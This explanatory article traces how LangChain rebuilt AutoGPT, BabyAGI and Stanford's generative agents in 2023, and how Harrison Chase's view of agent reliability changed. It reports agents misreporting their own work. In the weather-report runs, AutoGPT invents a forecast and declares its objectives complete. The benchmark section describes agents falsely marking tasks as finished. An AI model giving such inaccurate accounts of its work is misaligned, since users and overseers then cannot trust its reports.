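# Harrison Chase on AutoGPT, BabyAGI and the autonomous agent wave of 2023

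## What were AutoGPT and BabyAGI, and how did LangChain rebuild them?

AutoGPT and BabyAGI are open-source programs from spring 2023 that run a language model in a loop to pursue a goal with little human input. LangChain, a company that makes software for building applications on language models, rebuilt the core loop of each and published the result as experimental code within three weeks of AutoGPT's release. Harrison Chase, LangChain's co-founder and chief executive, co-wrote that code. Around the same time, he told an interviewer that most agents, unless very narrow, were closer to demos than to useful products.

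Chase started LangChain as an open-source Python package. In Arize's *Future of Agents with Harrison Chase, Founder of LangChain* (2023), an interview from about April 2023, he said the idea came from conversations with friends who were building on language models and kept writing the same pieces of code. The package gave those pieces standard interfaces, so developers could swap one company's model for another's, and added ready-made ways to combine them.

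### Models, tools and loops

A large language model (LLM) is a program that is trained on text and produces text in reply to a prompt. On its own it cannot look up today's weather or save a file. For tasks like these it needs tools, such as a search engine, a database or a code runner. The model writes the name of the tool and the input, and ordinary software runs the tool and puts the output into the next prompt.

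The simplest way to combine such parts is a chain, a sequence of model calls whose order the programmer fixed in advance. Chase's example in the interview was a program that answers questions about a database. One call turns the user's question into a database query, the program runs the query, and another call turns the output into plain English. If the model writes a faulty query and the database returns an error, the chain fails because the programmer wrote no step for handling it. In an agent, the language model decides which step to take next, so it can read the error, correct the query and try again.

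LangChain's stock agent followed ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), a method that Yao and colleagues proposed in 2022. It works like this:

1. The user gives the agent a task.
2. The model writes a thought about what to do.
3. The model names one tool and the input for it.
4. The program runs the tool and shows the model the output.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model judges that it has finished.

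This cycle runs in a while-loop, which is code that repeats until some condition ends it. The systems described below are all variations on this agent loop.

### The wave of spring 2023

Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that Toran Bruce Richards uploaded AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. Richards was the Edinburgh-based founder of Significant Gravitas, a company that applies video-game techniques outside gaming. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle who did not work as a software developer, created BabyAGI. He had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could run the whole company. A friend came up with the name BabyAGI.

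BabyAGI became public on 2 April, after AutoGPT. *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, a Latent Space essay from the same month, pointed out that neither contained much machine learning. Both repeatedly sent prompts to existing models. BabyAGI began with fewer than 150 lines of code, while AutoGPT had about 7,300 and could post tweets, generate images and start further agents. In Richards's first demonstration of AutoGPT, the goal was to run businesses to increase the user's net worth.

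Interest in AutoGPT grew very fast on GitHub, where programmers share code and star projects they like. Changelog Nightly's *Auto-GPT, MochiDiffusion, LMFlow, GPTeacher, ChatGPT-Plugins-Collection and more!* (2023) listed AutoGPT with 2,104 stars on 2 April. Eleven days later, Changelog Nightly's *DeepSpeedExamples, ControlNet-v1-1-nightly, SwipeActions, ImageReward, safeline and more!* (2023) listed it with 50,278, of which 11,969 had arrived in one day. LangChain's own repository, already well known, had 25,746. Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* shows AutoGPT with about 187,900 stars on 1 November 2026, so more than a quarter of that total came in the first two weeks. Starring a project takes only one click, so stars are better evidence of curiosity than of use.

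### Why long tasks needed a different memory

"Increase my net worth" is a different sort of request from "what is the capital of Peru?", and the technical differences between these programs and LangChain's existing agents mostly follow from that. Chase said in the interview that ReAct agents typically answered a specific question with perhaps one to four tool calls. LangChain drew the same contrast in a company post of 18 April 2023. (Chase mentioned in the interview having "just" written a blog post on the subject. This is probably the one, though LangChain published it as a company.)

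LangChain's agents had kept a list of every step so far and pasted the full list into each new prompt. This works for four steps, but every model has a context window, which is the most text it can take in at one time. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, if the window holds 8,192 tokens and each step adds 500 tokens of thought, command and result, the history fills the window after about 16 steps (8,192 ÷ 500 ≈ 16.4). In practice it fills sooner, because the instructions and the reply need room too. Cost becomes a problem well before that, because each call sends the whole history again. Over 16 calls, the user pays for 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 15) = 60,000 tokens of repeated history.

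AutoGPT and BabyAGI instead used retrieval-based memory, which fetches only the most relevant past steps. The steps go into a vector store, a database that finds text by similarity of meaning. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers (1,536 in LangChain's examples), and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. To search, the program converts the query in the same way and takes the nearest matches. If it fetches five steps of 500 tokens each, every call carries 2,500 tokens of history, whether the agent is on step 16 or step 1,600.

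LangChain already had this kind of memory, but had used it for conversations between a user and an agent. Using it for the agent's interactions with its tools was new. The drawback is that if the search misses an important step, the model has no record that it happened.

### The AutoGPT loop

The code for both rebuilds survives in a single contribution to LangChain's repository, by Behal and Chase, in *Agents 4 18*. Their AutoGPT goes round as follows:

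1. The program writes a prompt. This contains the agent's name and role, an instruction to decide "without seeking user assistance", the user's goals, the available tools with the inputs each one takes, and the format for the reply. One extra command, "finish", goes at the end of the tool list.
2. The program searches the vector store, using the last ten messages as its query, and adds the past steps that come back. If the prompt then exceeds 2,500 tokens, it drops retrieved steps until the rest fit. It also adds recent messages word for word, as far as a second limit allows.
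3. The model replies with its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, some self-criticism and exactly one command.
4. If the command is "finish", the loop ends and the user gets the model's closing message.
5. Otherwise the program runs the tool the model chose. If the model has named a tool that doesn't exist, or garbled the format, the program puts an error message where the result would go, and the model can try again.
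6. The program stores the reply and the result together in the vector store, and returns to step 1.

The underlying method is still ReAct, in which the model picks one action, gets the result and picks another. The model also writes out a plan each time, but the program reads only the command. The plan has an effect only if it appears again in a later prompt and the model follows it.

### The BabyAGI loop

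BabyAGI keeps the plan in a task list managed by the program, rather than in the model's reply. It uses three prompts: one to carry out a task, one to create new tasks and one to put the tasks in order.

1. The list starts with a single task, by default "Make a todo list".
2. The program takes the first task off the list and gives it to the model, along with the overall objective and the names of up to five completed tasks from the vector store.
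3. The program stores the result.
4. A second prompt gives the model that result and the unfinished tasks, and asks for new tasks that don't overlap with them.
5. A third prompt asks the model to reorder the whole list, with the instruction "Do not remove any tasks."
6. The program returns to step 2.

LangChain considered this separation of planning from execution one of the more important differences from its own agents, and soon reused the idea in its Plan-and-Execute agents. It reasoned that an explicit list helps the model keep track of its progress. The company had noticed that its ordinary agents sometimes lost track of the original objective on tasks with many steps. It acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal and offered no measurements.

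Kahn also reported a more basic limitation in Nakajima's original, which did not act on its own answers. A model told to check the weather only wrote something about checking the weather. Behal and Chase's first BabyAGI notebook (a document that mixes code with its output) kept this design, and introduced BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Their second notebook put a ReAct agent with a search tool in the execution step, so the agent's loop ran inside BabyAGI's.

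### One weather report, three runs

Behal and Chase gave all of these the same small task, writing that day's weather report for San Francisco, which makes the loops easy to compare.

AutoGPT had tools for searching, writing files and reading files, and it needed three calls to the model. On the first call, the model chose to search for the current weather, and the search returned 54°F and sunny. On the second, it wrote a short report to a file, and on the third it issued the "finish" command. The third prompt came less than half a minute after the first.

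The loop worked in that it did the steps in a sensible order and stopped, but the model made up the forecast in its report. The report gives a high of 62°F, a low of 50°F and no chance of rain, none of which was in the search result. The model had written in the self-criticism field that the report needed to be accurate, but nothing in the loop checked this, and the model went on to declare its objectives complete.

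By the third call in the same run, the prompt contained only the latest tool result word for word, and the two earlier steps were retrieved from the vector store. This seems to have happened earlier than the programmers intended, because the code measures retrieved memories in characters and the rest of the prompt in tokens. A token is around four characters of English, so the memories used up far more of the allowance than they should have.

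BabyAGI without tools did much worse. Its first result was a reasonable five-item plan, which the next two prompts turned into eleven tasks, including a check of the forecast for the next three months. For the second task, the model wrote that it would check the temperature but did not. For the third, it reported a "moderate" UV index without a source. The loop then reached the three-round limit that Behal and Chase had set, with the report still last on the list. In the second notebook, they described this version's execution step as "just an LLM which made stuff up".

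With a search tool, BabyAGI found a real temperature in its second round and wrote two sentences that could pass for a brief weather report, though it had again invented the forecast in the second. A person would have stopped there, but BabyAGI had no "finish" command, and its list grew from eight tasks to nineteen. The next task was "Format the report for readability", and the model responded with general advice about headings and bullet points.

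The code offers a likely explanation for that silly-looking last answer. BabyAGI stores the full result of each task but passes on only the tasks' names when it retrieves past work, so the model that had to format the report was never given the report.

These are single runs of a demonstration, so they don't show how often either loop succeeded. Three rounds is also a tight limit for BabyAGI. Still, a loop that keeps adding tasks and may not remove any is unlikely to finish a small job quickly, even with a higher limit.

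### What LangChain copied, and what it changed

LangChain says it took the logic for building the prompts and the while-loop that runs the agent from each project. It put both in langchain.experimental, a part of its library for newer code whose design it had not settled. LangChain calls such agents "fairly experimental" in *Autonomous Agents*, a documentation page for the JavaScript version.

LangChain's versions copied the originals fairly literally. The AutoGPT prompt lists "GPT-3.5 powered Agents" among the model's resources, although the example supplies no such agents. A comment in the BabyAGI code describes storing the result in Pinecone, a commercial vector store, but the line next to it works with any vector store.

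That line is also a fair summary of what LangChain added. Nakajima's program depended on OpenAI's models and on Pinecone. In the rebuilt versions, as was usual with LangChain, a developer could change the language model, the vector store or the tools without rewriting the loop. Behal and Chase's examples used FAISS, a free vector store that runs on the user's computer.

Accounts from the time differ on whether the original AutoGPT and BabyAGI used LangChain. Kahn described such programs as connecting GPT-4 to LangChain and Pinecone. Latent Space found that neither used LangChain, though BabyAGI had adopted it and then removed it. Latent Space's account is more specific about the code and is probably right. BabyAGI's brief use of LangChain may explain Kahn's description.

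### The brakes

A loop that calls a paid service needs a way to stop. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that accidentally running up large bills was the most immediate risk of these programs.

LangChain's version of BabyAGI had an optional limit on the number of rounds. According to a comment in the notebook, the program "will keep on going forever" without it. This is true because the code has no other way to end the loop, even if the task list is empty.

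Richards's original AutoGPT asked the user to approve each step by default, and users who wanted it to run unattended had to switch to a "continuous" mode, with or without a limit on the number of steps. LangChain's version reversed the default, leaving human feedback off unless the developer turned it on. When it was on, the program asked for comments after the tool had run, so a user could object to an action but could not prevent it. The comments were then saved in the vector store with the rest of the step, and they reached the model only if a later search retrieved that step.

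Typing "q" or "stop" was also meant to quit the program, but this could not work because the code added a line break before the user's text and then checked whether the result was exactly "q" or "stop". The program also had no working limit on the number of rounds. It counted them, under a comment about stopping at a limit, but never compared the count with anything. LangChain's *Experimental Modules*, the reference documentation for the two classes, accordingly lists a maximum number of iterations for BabyAGI and none for AutoGPT. This first version of AutoGPT stopped only when the model signalled that it was done, the program crashed, or the user killed it.

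The feedback option was not a safety control. It would be unfair to criticize LangChain much for this, because the code was days old and LangChain had labelled it experimental.

### Autonomous agents and agent simulations

In a post on 18 April, LangChain sorted four projects into two groups. AutoGPT and BabyAGI were "autonomous agents", which were novel for their long-term goals and the planning and memory that such goals require. The other two were "agent simulations", which were interesting for how agents interact in a simulated setting.

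One of these was CAMEL, a research project in which two agents with different roles talk to each other as equals until they complete a task. In LangChain's example, a stock trader instructed a Python programmer to build a trading bot. The example had a limit of 30 turns, and this limit did work. The other was Stanford's generative agents, a simulation with 25 characters. LangChain took its memory system but not its simulated world.

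## What did LangChain take from Stanford's generative agents?

The simulated world was Smallville, a small town in the style of the video game The Sims. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) gave each of its 25 characters a one-paragraph biography and let a language model, GPT-3.5, decide what they did and said. They wanted behaviour that stayed believable over days, which is hard to achieve. For example, when the model chose an action for a student named Klaus at noon, 12:30 and 1 pm, it chose lunch each time.

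### Memory, reflection and planning

Each character has a memory stream, which is a list in plain English of everything the character has done or noticed ("The refrigerator is empty"). The full list soon outgrows the context window, so the program chooses memories by adding up three scores:

- **Recency** falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10, which the model assigns when the program stores the memory. The prompt offers brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10.
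- **Relevance** is how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program measures it much as a vector store does.

The program rescales each score to between 0 and 1, adds the three with equal weight, and puts the highest-scoring memories into the prompt.

Reflection here means drawing general conclusions from memories, though other researchers use the word for a model checking its own work. It starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The program shows the model the character's last 100 memories and asks for the three most salient questions those memories could answer. It searches the memory stream for memories relevant to each question, then asks the model for five insights and the memories that support them. The program saves the insights to the stream as new memories, so later reflections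 can build on earlier ones.

An example with Klaus shows why reflection helps. When a user asked which acquaintance Klaus would choose to spend an hour with, the model without reflection picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour whom Klaus saw often but only in passing. With reflection, the memory stream also included the conclusion that Klaus cared about research, and the model picked Maria, who did research too.

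Planning keeps an agent from eating lunch three times in a day. The model sketches each day in five to eight chunks, then breaks these into hour-long chunks and finally into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. The plan also goes into the memory stream, and the model can revise it in response to events.

### Were the characters believable?

Park and colleagues tested this by interviewing the characters after two game days. There were 25 questions, on subjects such as the character's daily schedule, who was running for mayor, and what to do about a burning breakfast. The researchers got answers from the full system, from three versions without some of its parts, and from crowdworkers who had watched a replay of the character's life. A hundred evaluators then ranked the answers from most to least believable. The researchers turned the rankings into ratings, using a system like the one that ranks chess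 players:

| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memories, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memories. I would not read much into the software outscoring people, and neither did the researchers, who wanted only a basic standard of competence for comparison. Four of the 25 crowdworkers' first attempts fell below that standard, and other workers had to redo them.

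Between versions of the agents, access to plain memories of events added 4.43 points, planning added another 1.24, and reflection a further 3.01. Planning added the least in this test, but interviews are a poor way to detect the mistakes it prevents, such as an agent eating lunch three times.

The memory also failed in ways that matter for what LangChain did next. Sometimes the search missed a memory. Rajiv, a painter, had heard that Sam was running for mayor but told the interviewer he hadn't been following the election closely. Sometimes the search found only part of what was needed. Tom knew what he was supposed to discuss at Isabella's Valentine's Day party but wasn't sure there was a party. Sometimes the model added details. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko said that her neighbour,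 Adam Smith, had written *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the 18th-century economist of the same name.

Such lapses did not stop news from spreading. Only Isabella knew about her party at the start, but after two days 13 of the 25 characters did. Five of the 12 she invited turned up. Of the other seven, three cited conflicting commitments, and four said they were interested but never planned to go. The two-day simulation took several days to run and cost thousands of dollars.

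### What LangChain rebuilt

LangChain added the code in April 2023 through a contribution called *Generative Characters*, which lists Chase as a co-author. Its two main parts were a general-purpose retriever, which searches the memories, and a notebook that used the retriever to run a couple of characters. The description called the memory "an interesting component to build off" and said the daily plans were left out "for now" because they were less useful without a virtual world.

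LangChain's *Time Weighted VectorStore Retriever* gives the formula for scoring a memory:

score = similarity + (1 − decay rate)^(hours since last access)

The default decay rate is 0.01. In one of LangChain's tests, a memory has a similarity of 0.7 and the program last used it 2.5 hours ago. Its score is 0.7 + 0.99^2.5 ≈ 0.7 + 0.975 = 1.675. Each retrieval resets the time since last use to zero, so memories that come up often keep a high recency score.

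For the characters, the retriever also adds importance to each memory's score. The model rates each one from 1 to 10 with almost the same prompt as in Smallville, and the program divides the rating by 10 and multiplies it by 0.15. With a rating of 8, the memory in the example would gain 0.12 and score 1.795.

This makes importance count for much less than in the original, where it had the same weight as relevance. LangChain did that on purpose, according to a comment in the code. The program also read only the first digit of the rating, presumably by mistake, so a 10 (such as a break-up) counted the same as a 1 (such as brushing one's teeth). LangChain fixed this in a later version.

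Recency had little effect in the notebook either, because the retriever used the computer's real clock and a simulated day took far less than a day to run. Even after a full hour, the recency score falls only from 1 to 0.99, so memories of breakfast and dinner would have scored almost the same on recency. LangChain's *How to use a time-weighted vector store retriever*, a later guide with output from October 2024, keeps the formula and shows how to substitute a virtual clock.

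### Tommie's dog

The notebook's main character is Tommie, a 25-year-old who has just moved to a new town and needs a job. Tommie starts with seven memories, one of them about a childhood dog named Bruno. The program then supplies 28 events from one day, including bitter coffee, a fruitless job fair and a frisbee in the face, and the model writes a reaction to each. The user interviews Tommie before and after these events.

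In the first version, from about 16 April, the model (writing as Tommie) remembered Bruno and described him as a golden retriever, though no stored memory gives a breed. Isabella embellished in a similar way about Sam. The added detail is believable, which shows that believability is not a sufficient standard for an agent that has to get things right.

Two other answers in that run were odder. Tommie had found the coffee filters that morning, and the program had stored this, but the model later generated an answer in which Tommie had run out and used a paper towel instead. Tommie also denied ever having talked to Eve, a career counsellor and the notebook's second character, just after a short conversation with her. The code shows that the program stored only replies labelled as speech. The model's only reply in that conversation lacked the label, so Tommie had no memory of the conversation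 to retrieve.

A week later the notebook had changed. *Commit Graph*, a copy of the repository's history, shows that Zander Chase (not Harrison Chase) moved the characters' code into LangChain's experimental library on 23 April. In the new notebook, Tommie again starts with the memory of Bruno, but when the user asks about the childhood dog, the model replies, "I actually didn't have a childhood dog".

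This time the memory was certainly there. LangChain printed summaries of Tommie's character near the start and at the end of the same run, and they mention a childhood dog and a fond memory of a childhood pet. The model wrote both summaries from retrieved memories, so the program could retrieve the memory of Bruno.

It's tempting to blame the search anyway, but several things happen between the question and the answer. In the first version's code, which the later notebook's description broadly matches, they are:

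1. The model names the main "entity" in what the user said. This could be the dog, or the person asking.
2. The program builds two searches from that answer. One is about Tommie's relationship with the entity, and the other is about what the entity is doing.
3. Each search returns up to 15 memories.
4. The model condenses the results into a short summary.
5. The program puts the summary into the final prompt, with as many recent memories as fit, and the model writes Tommie's reply.

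The model could have picked an unhelpful entity, the search could have ranked Bruno too low, the summary could have omitted him, or the last call could have failed to use the information about him. The notebook prints only the reply, so we can't tell which of these happened. The denial also doesn't show that the new code was worse than the old, because each version ran only once and Tommie's description had changed slightly (he was now "talkative").

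### The reflection that never ran

LangChain copied the reflection procedure fairly closely. The model receives the last 50 memories instead of 100, proposes three questions, and draws five insights for each. The prompt still includes an instruction to identify which memories support each insight, but the program doesn't use the answer.

Reflection starts when the total importance of new memories passes a threshold. LangChain set this at 8 for Tommie, describing it in a comment as a "relatively low number" chosen to show how reflection works, but it was far too high. Because of the 0.15 weight and the first-digit error, each memory could add at most 0.135 to the total, so Tommie needed at least 60 memories to pass 8. By my count, the program stored 43 in the first run: seven at the start, 28 events and eight interview answers. The code prints a line whenever a character reflects, and no such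 line appears in the output.

Correcting the error would not have been enough, since reaching LangChain's threshold of 8 would still have required 54 memories with the highest rating. Each rating point adds only 0.015 to LangChain's total, so a threshold of 8 corresponds to about 533 points in Smallville, where the threshold was 150.

The high threshold may have protected the next version from a bug. In the library code from later that spring, LangChain stored each insight with the same function that checked the threshold, and reset the total only after the reflection ended. The first insight would therefore have started a second reflection, whose first insight would have started a third, and so on until the program crashed or someone stopped it. The original notebook had a check to prevent this. LangChain dropped it when moving the code to the library and added one back in a later version.

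### Why the memory and not the town

LangChain wrote in its company post of 18 April that it made this choice because the town seemed complex and hard to generalize, while the retriever looked useful for other things. This makes sense for a company whose product is reusable parts, since a developer building an assistant may well want it to remember last month's conversations but has little use for a simulated town.

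In the interview with Arize, Chase named long-term memory and more general tool use as the two places where agents were heading. He liked the way the Stanford system weighted memories by time and importance, and he was especially interested in reflection, the one part of the system that LangChain's notebook had described in detail but never used. People don't remember every tomato they have eaten, he said, but over time they learn that they don't like tomatoes. He expected to see more memory that learns this way, by condensing many events into one piece of knowledge.

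## Why did Chase say that open-ended loops were unreliable?

Chase's explanation changed over about a year. During the wave, he said that agents were hard to debug and that only narrow ones worked. Looking back in November 2023 and June 2024, he put more of the blame on the design, which left nearly every decision to models that were bad at planning.

### April 2023: "cool Twitter demos"

Chase said in the interview with Arize that most agents without a narrow focus were "cool Twitter demos" more than anything else. They worked in some cases and went "off the rails" in others. The better ones he had seen had few tools and a carefully written prompt. Some ran code and others searched documents. He said that an ordinary search handles most questions well, but an agent can also handle the awkward ones, for example by loosening a filter that returned no results.

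Chase thought the main obstacle to wider use was quality rather than speed. He believed agents weren't good enough because developers couldn't easily see what was happening inside them, and so couldn't fix them. For example, when Tommie denied ever having had a dog, no one could tell from the notebook which step had failed. Chase's remedy was to log the inputs and outputs of each step and read them. He had once asked an experienced developer about metrics, and the developer had none and just looked at the outputs.

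Arize sells software for this kind of monitoring and had connected it to LangChain's, so debugging probably got more attention in this setting than it would have elsewhere.

Chase complained about how well agents worked that month, but he still thought they were the right thing to build. His "hottest take" in the interview was that everything people built as a chain should be an agent, because a chain can't recover from errors or handle unusual cases. He also liked that AutoGPT and BabyAGI had moved away from the chat window towards an interface where a person could approve or refuse particular actions.

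Chase probably gave this verdict in mid-April, within about three weeks of AutoGPT's release. Arize's introduction to the interview places the recording at the company's summit, which was under way on 26 April according to a press release from Arize (2023). But Chase mentions that they are recording "a bit before the event", and that the Stanford paper, which appeared on 7 April, came out "this week". LangChain's post of 18 April also fits a mid-April date, if it is the one he had "just" written.

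### Seven challenges

That spring, Chase (2023), in *Agents*, broke the problem into seven parts. This was a lecture for the LLM Bootcamp, a course by Full Stack Deep Learning, which published it on 25 May. Chase's slides for *Agents* suggest fixes for each part:

1. The agent should use a tool when it needs one. A developer can give instructions, describe the tools in the prompt, pick out the relevant tools beforehand, show the model some examples, or use a model with special training in tool use.
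2. The agent should not use a tool when it doesn't need one. Instructions help here too, and so does a "human input" tool, which makes turning to the user one of the model's options.
3. The program has to turn the model's text into an exact command. The developer can specify a strict format and add code that repairs a faulty reply or asks for another.
4. The agent has to remember its previous steps. The program can keep them all in a list or retrieve only the relevant ones.
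5. The agent has to cope with long results. A search or database can return far more text than fits in a prompt, so the program can extract the useful parts, or store the whole result and search it later.
6. The agent has to stay focused. The program can repeat the objective, or separate planning from execution.
7. The developer has to evaluate the agent. This can mean checking the final result or checking the steps: whether the agent chose the right actions and inputs, in the right order, without wasting any.

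LangChain's AutoGPT already had several of these fixes, such as the strict reply format and retrieval of past steps, but the model still made up the forecast in its weather report. Evaluation is the only one of the seven items aimed at that kind of mistake.

According to the slides, either the model or a fixed rule decides when an agent stops, but their list of challenges doesn't include stopping. A year later, Chase called it one of the two main challenges.

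### Planning first

LangChain's most direct attempt at the sixth problem, staying focused, came on 10 May. The company's agents had chosen one action at a time, and LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023) introduced a type that wrote the whole plan first. (The post carries the team's name, not Chase's.)

LangChain attributed the change to users setting more complex objectives and developers beginning to rely on agents in real products. Prompts grew longer because complex objectives need more history and reliable tool use needs more instructions, and most models had trouble with these longer prompts.

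The new agents worked like this:

1. The user gives an objective.
2. A language model, the planner, writes a list of steps.
3. The program splits the model's text into separate items.
4. For each item, an executor decides which tools to use and carries out the step. LangChain used its ordinary ReAct agent for this.
5. The program passes the results of earlier steps along as a list, and goes on until it reaches the end of the plan.

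Unlike BabyAGI, which inspired the design, LangChain's planner ran only once, so the list of steps had a fixed length and the agent would normally reach the end of it. However, if the second step showed that the plan was wrong, the agent still went on to the third. LangChain listed revising the plan as future work.

The other drawback of Plan-and-Execute agents was that they made more calls to the model. For a task that needs five tool calls, a ReAct agent makes six model calls, five to choose the tools and one to write the answer. If a Plan-and-Execute agent treats each tool call as a separate step, it makes one call for the plan and two for each step (one to choose the tool and one to report the result), or eleven in total. LangChain hoped that smaller, cheaper models could eventually make many of these calls, because each would have a simpler job.

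The company expected that separating planning from execution would make both more reliable, but it described the improvements as "largely theoretical, or at the very least not benchmarked". It pointed to the Plan-and-Solve paper, an academic study of a similar idea, for a more rigorous evaluation.

### November 2023: five levels of freedom

By the autumn, Chase had a more general explanation of what was wrong. On 6 November, OpenAI released GPTs and the Assistants API, which let people build agents around its models. Three weeks later, in *OpenAI's Bet on a Cognitive Architecture*, Chase (2023) described both as a gamble on a design that didn't yet work well.

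A cognitive architecture, in Chase's usage, is the arrangement of model calls, data and decisions between a user's input and the output. He had picked up the term from Flo Crivello, the founder of an agent start-up called Lindy. The post sorts these arrangements into five levels, according to how much the model decides:

1. A single model call produces the output.
2. A chain of calls produces the output, in an order that the programmer fixed.
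3. The model acts as a router, choosing which tool, data source or prompt to use.
4. In a state machine, the model moves between steps, possibly in a loop, but the programmer has listed the permitted moves in code.
5. In an agent, the model alone decides what comes next.

Chase put OpenAI's new products at the fifth level. He wrote that AutoGPT had used the same architecture, with more tools, more persistent memory and generally larger tasks. He added that this design was "by all accounts" not reliable enough for serious applications. OpenAI was betting that the problems would go away over time.

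Chase argued that nearly all the useful "autonomous agents" differed from this design in one of two ways. Many weren't agents in his sense. GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research reports, was a complex chain. It split a question into sub-questions, found links for each, summarised the pages and combined the summaries. Sweep, a coding tool, was a state machine. It searched the code, made a plan, carried it out and then checked the result, a step it couldn't decide to skip. If the check failed, it made a new plan.

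The others did use the fifth design, but their developers chose much of the information that the model received. For example, an agent that answers questions about a database needs to know which tables exist. The model can "pull" the list of tables by calling a tool, though it may not call it, or the program can "push" the list by putting it into the prompt from the start. Chase wrote that the most reliable agents relied heavily on pushing.

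This is in tension with Chase's hottest take in April, that every chain should have been an agent. He now thought that many of the best "agents" were actually chains or state machines. He could have held both views, since the first was about what people should eventually build and the second was about what worked in 2023, but his emphasis had clearly changed.

Chase cited two public examples and what he had seen of other teams' work, but gave no failure rates for either kind of system. LangChain also sold tools for building the customised kind.

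### June 2024: too general, and bad at finishing

Chase gave his fullest explanation of AutoGPT's failure in a June 2024 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*. He said that AutoGPT had excited people because its design was very general and unconstrained, but that the tasks businesses wanted to automate were much more specific and came with rules about how to do them.

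In addition to his point about what customers wanted, Chase said that the models at first couldn't reason well enough to choose even a sensible first step. Prompts that asked them to think step by step helped, as did ReAct, and developers later trained much of this reasoning into newer models. Two main problems remained.

One reason Chase gave was that models struggled with planning over long tasks. A simple loop doesn't explicitly prompt the model for a plan, so the model has to come up with one, keep track of it and follow it over many separate calls.

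The other problem was determining when the job was done. A model might write a five-step plan, do the first step and report that it had finished. Or it might find a wrong answer on the internet and return it. Developers had responded by adding explicit steps that made the model write a plan and check its own work. Chase expected both to become part of the models' training.

For businesses, Chase recommended custom cognitive architectures, in which a person does some of the planning instead of the model. In a system that handles refund requests, for example, the programmer could make the program always look up the order first. The model then classifies the request as being about a late parcel, a faulty product or something else, and each category leads to a different set of permitted steps. The model still interprets the customer's message and writes the reply, but it can't issue a refund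 before the program has found the order. In an open-ended loop, the model might follow the same steps, but the program wouldn't enforce their order.

Such systems took more engineering work, which Chase thought was why they did not appear until 2024. He named customer support as the area where agents were having an impact, and mentioned a support bot from the payments company Klarna. When the interviewer Sonya Huang pointed out that a recent general coding agent solved only 12.5% of the software problems in a test, he replied that v0, a narrower tool from the company Vercel, was probably much more reliable, but he gave no figure for it.

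### What the tests of 2023 found

Researchers did measure AutoGPT at the time, and their results support some parts of this diagnosis better than others.

In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) tested AutoGPT on 466 questions that are easy to understand but tedious to answer. One asks how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. Each question has one short answer, so a program can mark it. Level 1 questions take up to about five steps and at most one tool, level 2 questions roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and level 3 questions any number of either. One of the researchers, Craig Swift, worked at AutoGPT, so this wasn't a hostile test.

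| Who or what answered | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with plugins that a person chose | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, running on GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (a newer version) alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |

AutoGPT's score at level 2 amounts to one correct answer out of 245. Across all three levels, it got about 22 questions right, while GPT-4 without a loop or tools got about 20. It was also slow, averaging 7.6 minutes on level 1 questions, compared with 6.8 minutes for people and about 11 seconds for GPT-4 alone.

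AutoGPT's sharp drop between levels 1 and 2 fits Chase's point about long plans, but it isn't strong evidence by itself, because every other AI system in the table also did much worse at level 2. The stronger evidence is that AutoGPT scored below GPT-4 alone there, so the loop seems to have done more harm than good on longer tasks. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the way AutoGPT called GPT-4, including its prompt and settings, might be partly responsible, and thought it needed testing again.

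The results fit less well with the idea that AutoGPT failed because its goals were too open-ended. It got most questions like "How many patients enrolled in this trial?" wrong, even though these are very specific goals.

An earlier study, *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023), reported more favorable results. The researchers built AutoGPT-style agents for two simulated environments. In WebShop, the agent had to search more than a million listings copied from Amazon and buy a product that matched a description. In ALFWorld, a text game, it had to do household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. They ran 50 shopping tasks and 134 games, and compared the agents with smaller models that other researchers had trained by imitation for each environment.

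With GPT-4, the agent bought something in 34 of the 50 shopping tasks and got the purchase entirely right in 12, a success rate of 24%. It succeeded in 48.5% of the games. The best imitation models succeeded in 22.7% of the shopping tasks and 30.6% of the games, although they could take more steps. Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT had shown its potential for practical use. That seems generous given the shopping results, but the agent did beat systems designed for these tasks.

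These agents had only a few tools, each with one to three examples of how to use it. The researchers noted that the agents performed poorly without the examples and significantly better with them. This gives some support to what Chase said in April about limited tools and careful prompts, and to the first fix on his slides.

The games also give the best evidence on how reliably agents detected that they had finished. With GPT-3.5, the agent marked 86.6% of the games as complete but succeeded in only 7.5%, so about nine in ten of those completions were false. Claude, Anthropic's model, did about as badly. GPT-4 did much better, but it's unclear how much better because the published figures are inconsistent. Its completion and success rates imply that about 17% of its completions were false, while its reported precision implies 37%.

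The same loop went from 7.5% to 48.5% when the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. This suggests that the model was a large part of the problem, perhaps a larger part than the loop. Getting stuck was also not unique to language models. One of the imitation models, given the task of putting a pepper shaker in a drawer, went to the same cabinet more than a dozen times in a row and eventually put away a salt shaker.

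*AutoGen* (2023), a paper by the developers of a rival framework of the same name, gives some support to Chase's remark about rules. It reports that on a set of small web tasks, it was hard to make AutoGPT follow the instructions accurately. The paper gives no scores for AutoGPT, and the developers had their own product to promote.

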